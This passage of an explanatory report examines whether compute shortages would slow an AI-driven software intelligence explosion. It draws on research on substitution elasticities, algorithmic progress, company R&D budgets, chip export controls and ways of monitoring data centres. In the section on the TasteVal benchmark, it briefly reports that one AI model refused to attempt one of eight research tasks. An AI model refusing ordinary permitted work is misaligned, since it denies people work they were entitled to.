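Research compute is the least reliable figure. Whitfill and Wu had no record of it, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The resulting estimates are far too low. They put the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million for 2023 and 2024 together, but the company spent about $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. If the estimates were all too low by the same factor, σ would not be affected, but nobody knows whether they were.

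This assumption weakens the second result most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in the data. Controlling for training compute then also removes all the variation in research compute, leaving only headcount. The −0.10 estimate therefore describes how headcount moved with relative prices and contains no separate information about how companies used their research compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

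The other data are rough too. The headcounts don't separate researchers from sales or office staff. Reliable wage data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years, so the other wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using in each year.

The paper repeats the analysis in several ways and describes the results as qualitatively similar. With DeepMind alone, for example, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, which is below the threshold. The formula would then have a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace, too high to matter much early in a takeoff.

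Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were right, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell to about zero. That argument is much weaker given the assumption that research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute. Their study shows that the answer depends heavily on whether research needs raw compute or near-frontier experiments, but it can't establish which.

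### The correction to r

Between these two results lies the case where σ is exactly 1. Research effort then has no ceiling, but additional labour has a diminishing effect:

F = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

F is research effort and ε (epsilon) is the importance of compute. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r were all above 1, and they used this case to correct those estimates for a fixed stock of hardware.

The estimate of ε comes from compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. It rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their stock compensation and uses a broader measure of R&D. The chosen value, two thirds, lies between these figures. With compute fixed, doubling labour then multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, instead of 2. Each doubling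 of labour therefore counts as only a third of a doubling of effort, so r falls to a third of its previous value.

The central estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. The upper end of the 90% interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. On these figures, a software takeoff on fixed hardware would almost certainly slow down after an initial surge.

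Ho and Whitfill also calculated r from company inputs instead of published papers. Since late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field had improved about threefold a year. Weighting compute and staff by their shares of spending gives an r of just under 1 before the correction and about 0.3 after it.

The correction assumes that each input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes. That holds in a competitive market where companies can buy as much compute and hire as many researchers as they want. If good researchers are too scarce to hire at any reasonable price, or companies spend too little on them for other reasons, compute's share overstates its importance. The result also depends on the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden lowered their r for scarce compute too, but ended at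 1.2 because they had started from about 4. Ho and Whitfill agree with them that the bottleneck reduces r but disagree about the starting value.

A weight of two thirds would also lower the CES ceilings. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 times today's pace to about 8, and at ρ = −0.5 it falls from 4 to just over 2.

### Could better researchers make do with less compute?

Forethought considers the estimates from other industries a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automation could raise it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Over longer periods,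 businesses reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, so estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research within weeks.

Automated researchers could also get more out of each chip by designing more informative experiments, running them at a smaller scale, stopping unpromising ones early and speeding up the code. A factory has few comparable options. For this reason, Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, has some doubts about one below 30, and puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. Forethought says the exact value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The difference appears to matter sooner under its own formula, in which a thousandfold increase in labour gives 10 times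 today's pace if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0.

Better design of experiments does not help if small tests give the wrong answer. Researchers would still have to confirm each promising idea near frontier scale, and better design doesn't reduce the compute needed for a test of a given size. The relevant quantity in Whitfill and Wu's formula is x, which rises as researchers get better at predicting the behaviour of large models from ever smaller ones. A high but constant x gives a company more useful experiments without changing the conditions for an explosion. The bottleneck loosens during a takeoff only if x keeps rising, so automated researchers would have to keep improving at these predictions.

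Efficiency gains get around the shortage more directly. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If both inputs kept growing together, progress in the growth model would again accelerate whenever r was above 1, even if compute and labour were poor substitutes.

More efficient algorithms don't let a company run more near-frontier experiments on the same chips, because the frontier advances too. Suppose a company has enough research compute for 100 tests, each using 1% as much compute as its largest training run. Its algorithms then become twice as efficient. Each test now produces a better model, but so does the largest training run. A test using 1% of that run's compute needs as many chips as before, so the company can still run only 100. If it instead kept its best model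 at the same level of capability, training and testing would both need less compute. That would increase the number of automated researchers for a while, but not how capable they are.

Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute in that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell. However, the number that each company can run may matter more than the world total. A company that spends 100 times as much on each model can also spend 100 times as much on experiments, and it can then run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Davidson guesses that this number has fallen a little at leading companies, which would make the lack of a slowdown much weaker evidence that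 such experiments aren't essential.

### Running the model on past conditions

The simple CES formula also gives absurd results for other starting points. Imagine a world with today's chips and a single AI researcher, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. With ρ = −0.5, the formula implies that billions of brilliant researchers could make progress only four times as fast. Yet the actual field, with several thousand ordinary researchers, is surely moving much more than four times as fast as that one person could. The formula treats its two inputs alike, so it also implies that if a company had today's staff and only an abacus, no amount or kind of additional compute could speed up its research more than fourfold.

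The history of AI research also counts against the formula. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, one should by now be so scarce that more of the other would be almost worthless. But companies pay very high salaries for good researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute. Davidson accepted this as a compelling objection to the simple formula and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2.

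The objection is much weaker if the second input is near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments relative to labour has changed far less than the amount of compute has, because companies used most of the growth in compute to train larger models. Companies would also have to spend ever more on compute to keep the number of experiments constant, which fits what they have done. Under the simple formula, they would have spent a smaller share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper.

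A thought experiment still counts against the near-frontier version. Suppose a company had OpenAI's chips but its employees thought ten times more slowly. If today's researchers are already close to the limit of what additional labour can achieve, the slower employees should have more compute than they could use. That seems doubtful, because they could use spare chips to search automatically through many model designs or run every test at a larger scale. Davidson said this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one.

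The dispute depends on whether small tests predict what happens in large models, and whether AI systems will improve those predictions. Data on past spending can't settle this. Ho and Whitfill propose two experiments. One would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they find. The other would check how well methods discovered in small training runs carry over to large ones, but it needs enough compute to train a leading model, which only a few companies have.

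### Work that takes time however many researchers there are

Even a company with plenty of chips could have to wait for training runs to finish. A leading model takes about three months to train, so if every new generation has to be trained from scratch, each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least that long. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, another Forethought note from 2025, examines how much this matters.

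According to the note, retraining would delay an explosion without preventing it. As algorithms become more efficient, a company can use part of the gain to shorten its training runs, so progress still accelerates. In the note's spreadsheet model, an explosion with an initial training run of 100 days takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other inputs are very extreme. With an initial run of 30 days, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. The delay could give an observer several more months of warning, provided there was something to detect at the start.

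Some calculations within a training run also have to wait for earlier ones. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that more chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Finishing one sooner requires faster chips or better methods. A company couldn't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable numbers could be only 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

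Automated researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they learn. Two teams that discover the same algorithm are no more useful than one. At present, copies of an AI system tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI systems can share code, results and their entire working memory without the years of training people need, so the switch from human to automated research might bring a large, one-time improvement in coordination.

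Standard growth models leave out this limit on working in parallel. Trammell assumes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

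An r below 1 still rules out a lasting acceleration on fixed inputs. But an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one, because historical growth rates are weak evidence of how well millions of researchers could work together. Trammell says this has barely been studied, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed period.

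### The time between rounds

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) focuses on what he calls the generation time, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. AI systems improve in steps, and a better system can't contribute until somebody has built it. Equations like Chan and colleagues' instead treat improvement as continuous, so that each gain immediately speeds up the search for the next.

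This matters because the most extreme forecasts depend on fitting an unlimited number of rounds into a limited time, as in Eth and Davidson's accelerating example. If no round can take less than, say, a month, there can be at most 12 in a year, and progress stays finite however much each round contributes. Ord proves that infinite growth in a finite time requires the time per round to shrink towards zero quickly enough, and he thinks it very unlikely that it can. Some loops are very short, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it in seconds. But such loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the model also changed.

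Ord's result rules out infinite progress, which few researchers expected, but still allows very fast progress. If software quality doubled in each monthly round, it would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. At the recent doubling time of 4.5 months, the same improvement takes four and a half years. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would give a decade of progress every year. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, continue at a fast but steady rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

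An outside observer who measured the pace of progress for a few months could not tell which of these phases would come next. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Knowing whether generation times were falling, and how much further they could fall, would help. He suggests requiring leading developers to report generation times, particularly for main training runs and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. A rival government would have no obvious way to measure these times itself.

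### What the forecasters conclude

Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software advances alone will produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. A rival could gain a dangerous lead from a much smaller increase.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this question to Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that the next three years would bring a feedback loop strong enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months on fixed compute and roughly fixed data. He said the evidence did not justify much more confidence than that. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

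Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Part of the gap between their forecasts may come from when they expect automation rather than how much they think compute would constrain it. Patel reports that the two did not consider the gap huge and agreed that governments need a plan on either estimate.

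## What does AI research so far show about its need for compute?

Compute is a serious bottleneck if better algorithms help only in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how far this was true of language models. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tried to account for that gain by reimplementing the main improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved.

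### Gains that grow with scale

The researchers started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed score. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, including the switch to transformers from the LSTM, an older type of network. Used together, the improvements produced only a 7.9-fold gain because they partly duplicated one another. Even with estimates from other studies for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100-fold.

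Larger models made up most of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Switching from the "Kaplan" rule to the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7. Improvements that work equally well at any scale multiply it by only 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same.

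Part of this progress would stop on fixed hardware. The transformer's advantage rose from roughly 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to 352-fold by 2023 because developers trained larger models, and the increase required no new discoveries. This supports the concern that historical estimates of r are too high for a fixed stock of chips.

However, a leading developer's existing chips already allow training at a large scale, where a new architecture with an advantage like the transformer's would improve efficiency immediately. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer made training 352 times more efficient at the scale of 2023, while everything else they accounted for produced about a tenfold gain over 11 years. A takeoff on existing chips would therefore need automated researchers to find something as important as the transformer, or to find small improvements much faster than people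 did.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case where better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training compute allows. Automated researchers might then invent much better algorithms that bring little benefit until the developer builds more data centres. This would give outside observers some warning, because the construction would have to come before the jump in capability.

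The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It is also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25%. They ran no experiments on data, which Epoch AI considers a possible source of most software progress, and left out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have contributed much of the progress since 2023.

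### Finding improvements in small experiments

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most important improvements, which help mainly in large models, were not easy to discover in small ones. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago classified advances as compute-independent if they help at any scale, and compute-dependent if they do little or even harm in small models. They tested several on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together made training 3.5 times as efficient. Compute-dependent advances can bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of historical gains to them.

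One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, a method for saving memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which rarely ran short of memory, so its benefits were not obvious. It became important as models grew.

Josephson concludes that developers need a lot of compute to find and confirm the largest advances, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder. But nearly all the compute-dependent advances in the survey were the transformer and its derivatives. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM even in very small models, so a researcher with a modest budget would almost certainly have noticed the improvement.

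The Chinchilla rule fits Josephson's argument better. The two rules perform about equally well at the small scales where researchers developed the Kaplan rule, and the difference appears only in larger models. But later studies traced the Kaplan rule's error partly to avoidable choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count, so more careful work on small models might have caught some of it.

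The compute that researchers used is a more direct test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Barnett used the original paper for each innovation to estimate how many calculations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The researchers who introduced the transformer used a single machine with eight chips. By Barnett's figures, those eight chips together had less than a tenth the speed of one H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies later bought by the tens of thousands.

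Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some still needed many chips for a short time. Barnett found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. He infers that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

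The compute used for AI innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. But the training compute of notable models has grown faster, at about 4.1-fold a year according to a figure that Gundlach and colleagues cite. A typical innovation has therefore used a shrinking fraction of a large training run, which is hard to reconcile with the view that useful experiments must be close to frontier scale.

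Barnett's count gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer, and it leaves out much of the compute used in discovery. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other researchers often do the large-scale testing later. The catalogue also excludes secret work at companies such as OpenAI and improvements made after a model's main training. However, researchers whose compute was actually capped would economise, so they might need less than the papers report.

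### How much companies spend on exploration

Company budgets include the failures and unpublished tests that papers omit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs for its released models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost only about $500 million. The R&D figure combines $3 billion for training with about $2 billion for research. Press reports gave $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread that cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so doubled the figure. Outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI separates training from research.

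*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
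| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77–90% went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so experiments alone took less than that. These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so their share of the calculations is smaller.

Even so, all three companies spent several times as much on working out what to train as on training it. The papers in Barnett's catalogue therefore probably show only a small part of what progress costs at a leading company. The budgets also suggest that such a company would enter a takeoff with plenty of compute for large experiments. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on its final training runs. Whitfill and Wu had assumed far less research compute than this when they estimated σ.

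These budgets show what companies chose to buy, which may be more than they needed. A company with cheap compute and scarce researchers has good reason to run experiments it could do without. Automated researchers might need less compute because they plan experiments more carefully, or they might have so many ideas to test that the compute shortage gets worse.

AI companies own or rent much more hardware than they did in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget and about seven times its 2024 total. A takeoff "on existing hardware" in late 2026 would start with far more experiment compute than one in late 2024.

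### Chinese developers under chip controls

American export controls have limited which chips Chinese companies can buy, so they offer a rough natural experiment. DeepSeek's final training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Meta used about 30.84 million hours, 11 times as many, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. Josephson attributes the difference to DeepSeek's better algorithms, including a design that activates only part of the network for each word and calculations that use fewer digits.

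But the comparison covers only the final run. If DeepSeek divided its spending as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, the experiments behind the model cost several times as much as that run. DeepSeek could also build on other people's discoveries. It developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale, so the company still needed a large cluster to benefit from them.

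Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the frontier can manage with less compute because it can read published research, hear rumours about what worked, or learn that something is possible. It can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this. Such a company should spend less of its budget on exploration, and MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't. A leader in a takeoff would have nobody to copy, so it couldn't get as far with few chips as the success of followers suggests.

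Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is a more recent case. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that its Kimi K3 came close to leading American systems despite the company's comparatively limited computing resources. However, Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official alleged Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, Kimi K3 is much weaker evidence of what a developer can do under chip controls.

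Moonshot seems to want much more compute. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) describes plans for a significantly larger successor and a search for more of Nvidia's advanced chips. In November 2026, after the United States had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of such chips, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this gap was expected to grow to 12 months or more if the company lost all its overseas computing.

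That forecast would be a useful measurement if we knew how much of Moonshot's compute is overseas. Suppose that the pace of releases tracks research effort, that the number of researchers stays the same, and that effort varies with compute to the power ε. Doubling the gap halves the pace, so

(share of compute remaining)^ε = ½

If Moonshot would lose half its compute, ε is 1 and research slows in proportion to the loss, but if it would lose 90%, ε is only about 0.3. The value of two thirds used earlier to correct r corresponds to a loss of about 65%. Because the forecast doesn't give the share of compute Moonshot would lose, it shows that Moonshot considers compute important but not how important.

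The forecast is also based on a company's expectations, and a delayed release may only mean that the final training run takes longer on fewer chips. The effect of the chip shortage is hard to isolate because OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 model to both. Losing chips is also different from a takeoff on fixed hardware, where the chips remain and the number of researchers grows enormously.

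### Do AI systems get more out of each experiment?

Automated researchers could ease the compute bottleneck by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability directly on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI system being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments.

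A system scores 2 if it needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result that took the best expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best systems' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results rose more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent systems have mainly got faster at reaching results that good researchers could also reach.

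Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, using an AI system to classify 540 of the models' final solutions. They found none with a major component that was new to the research literature, and none in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts produced none either, so the tasks may offer little reward for invention within 40 hours of computing. If takeoff on existing chips depends on an advance as important as the transformer, these results are little evidence of whether AI systems could find one.

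Some experiments suggest how AI models might use thinking in place of experiment compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think at length between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient with experiment compute, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%. AI models are also getting better at predicting experiment results in advance. On 1,173 past experiments, the best model had closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess and the lowest error that random variation allows. At the current rate of improvement, models would close 90% of that gap around October 2030.

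The average across eight tasks is uncertain because models' scores often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one task, though excluding that task for every model barely changed Opus 5.5's result. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's score.

The tasks also differ from frontier research in ways that favour AI. They provide a quick, reliable score throughout, whereas researchers at leading companies often have to devise their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so this comparison was unfair to the models.

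Most importantly for the bottleneck, TasteVal ran every experiment on one chip and did not test whether the resulting methods would work in a large model. It is good evidence that AI systems can save compute on small experiments, but it can't show that small experiments are enough. It also measures time saved on a single chip, which is not quite the same as needing fewer chips, because a longer sequence of experiments gives a researcher more chances to learn from each result.

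Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their trend would mean if it applied to frontier research. Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but their calculation left out the gains from choosing better experiments. Including those gains would make the acceleration self-sustaining under most of their assumptions, provided that AI directs all experiments and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests that experiments take more than that. On this calculation, the last stage of automation could matter far more than the earlier stages.

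TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. A system that designs efficient experiments could still waste compute on unpromising questions. A separate Anthropic benchmark tests a related skill by scoring how often AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, so this kind of judgement is hard to measure.

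### What AI researchers said

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and staff of leading AI companies. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by expanding, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

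Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad. Experiment compute would matter most in that case, because an automated workforce with many ideas and poor judgement would have to test a large number of them.

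People at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff have seen more of the recent progress firsthand, but they have commercial reasons for optimism, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. The interviewers invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the counts don't represent the field. Participants who didn't mention compute may still have thought it important. The interviews took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026.

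### Assigning compute at random

Companies with more compute also tend to have more researchers, better data and different goals, so their records can't isolate the effect of compute. Ho and Whitfill propose a trial that could isolate it by assigning compute budgets to teams at random. Every team would need the same problem and the same amount of time, and the budgets would have to cover a wide range, perhaps from 40 chip-hours to many thousands.

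The organisers should also vary the number of researchers, because a takeoff would change that number. If having ten times as many researchers improved results greatly on large budgets but hardly at all on small ones, that would be strong evidence of a bottleneck. If the extra researchers helped about as much at every budget, the case for a takeoff on existing chips would be stronger.

AI agents would make good participants because organisers can run many copies of the same agent with different compute budgets and repeat each test cheaply, whereas human teams differ in ability. Agents would also resemble the workforce in an actual takeoff more closely than people would. TasteVal already has suitable tasks and hidden test scores, though all its participants had the same amount of compute. However, agents might find existing solutions online or remember them from training, which would make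 research look less dependent on experiments than it is.

The trial would then need to test each team's best methods in progressively larger models, much as Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests, but smaller ones would show whether the benefits grew or shrank with scale. If discoveries made on small budgets still helped in large models, a rival could do much of the research for a takeoff on a small part of the hardware it already owns. If they usually failed in large models, the rival would need repeated access to very large clusters, which are much harder to hide than a few racks of chips.

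## What can another state see of new chips and data centres?

If discoveries from small experiments usually fail in large models, a takeoff might need more hardware than the rival already owns. The rival would then have to buy chips, raise money, find land and electricity, and build and cool a large site. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as easier to monitor than research on data and algorithms, because that research has no comparable physical bulk. Another state would get more warning from early signs of a new site but better measurements from later ones.

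### Chips and the factories that make them

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip or its main parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A rival that wanted far more chips than the world now produces would need these companies to expand. New chip factories take years to build, so other states would have plenty of notice.

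A rival could instead buy a larger share of existing output, which would give other states much less notice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying data centres assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. Orders come before sales, but outsiders seldom learn of individual orders.

Sales data identify the owners of most leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to a particular company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more research. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a million chips could fill one of the world's largest data centres. Sales data also don't show where owners keep their chips.

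A draft treaty, Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on sales records to guard against secret state projects, on the grounds that even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. But most of these records belong to companies in the United States and friendly countries, so Washington can learn more from them about Chinese purchases than Beijing can about American ones.

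Chips that China makes for itself leave fewer sales records abroad, but outsiders can still estimate how many it could make. Epoch AI does this for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, by estimating its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Such an estimate can't show where the chips are, but it gives outsiders an upper limit on Huawei's output two years ahead.

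### Money, land and permits

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment it can power. About $26 billion of that pays for servers and networks, and the rest pays for the building, land and utilities. Even the richest companies have trouble paying this much out of income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track in mid-2026 to exceed the cash from their operations. Companies in that position have to borrow or sell shares, and investors want to know how their money will be spent.

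Company filings can be very precise and can include details that satellites cannot see, such as the number of processors at a site. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave the number of processors and the power consumption for each phase of its Colossus 2 site in Memphis when it filed to sell shares to the public. Financial evidence is much weaker for a project that a government pays for directly, or in a country where companies disclose less.

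Free satellite images can show a data centre being built. The European satellite Sentinel-2 takes frequent pictures that are too coarse to show equipment but good enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Epoch AI learned from a news report that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings, and identified them as Amazon's because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

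Permits can describe a site before anyone builds it. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and power. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although at the largest sites it is increasingly often much lower. Applications may also include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. But plans change, many local governments don't publish permits online, and rules differ greatly between countries.

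Requests for a grid connection can also give early notice, since some grid operators publish the large new loads they expect. But a data centre can run without a grid connection. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that Colossus 2, one of the largest data centres in the world, had no utility power in mid-May 2026. All of its electricity came from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. An analyst who relied on grid records would have missed the data centre, though about 59 turbines were visible from above.

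### How much notice construction gives

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (January 2026) reported that the large data centres in Epoch AI's database took between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Many were due to reach full capacity within two years. Epoch AI now says that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

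Two of Epoch AI's site histories, *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger*, have enough dated images to show how much notice an observer would have had. The Horinger site is in Inner Mongolia, so its history also shows what outsiders can learn about a Chinese project.

| Site | Land clearing | First computing | Time between | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (239 MW) | 8 months | 946 MW, 15 months after land clearing |
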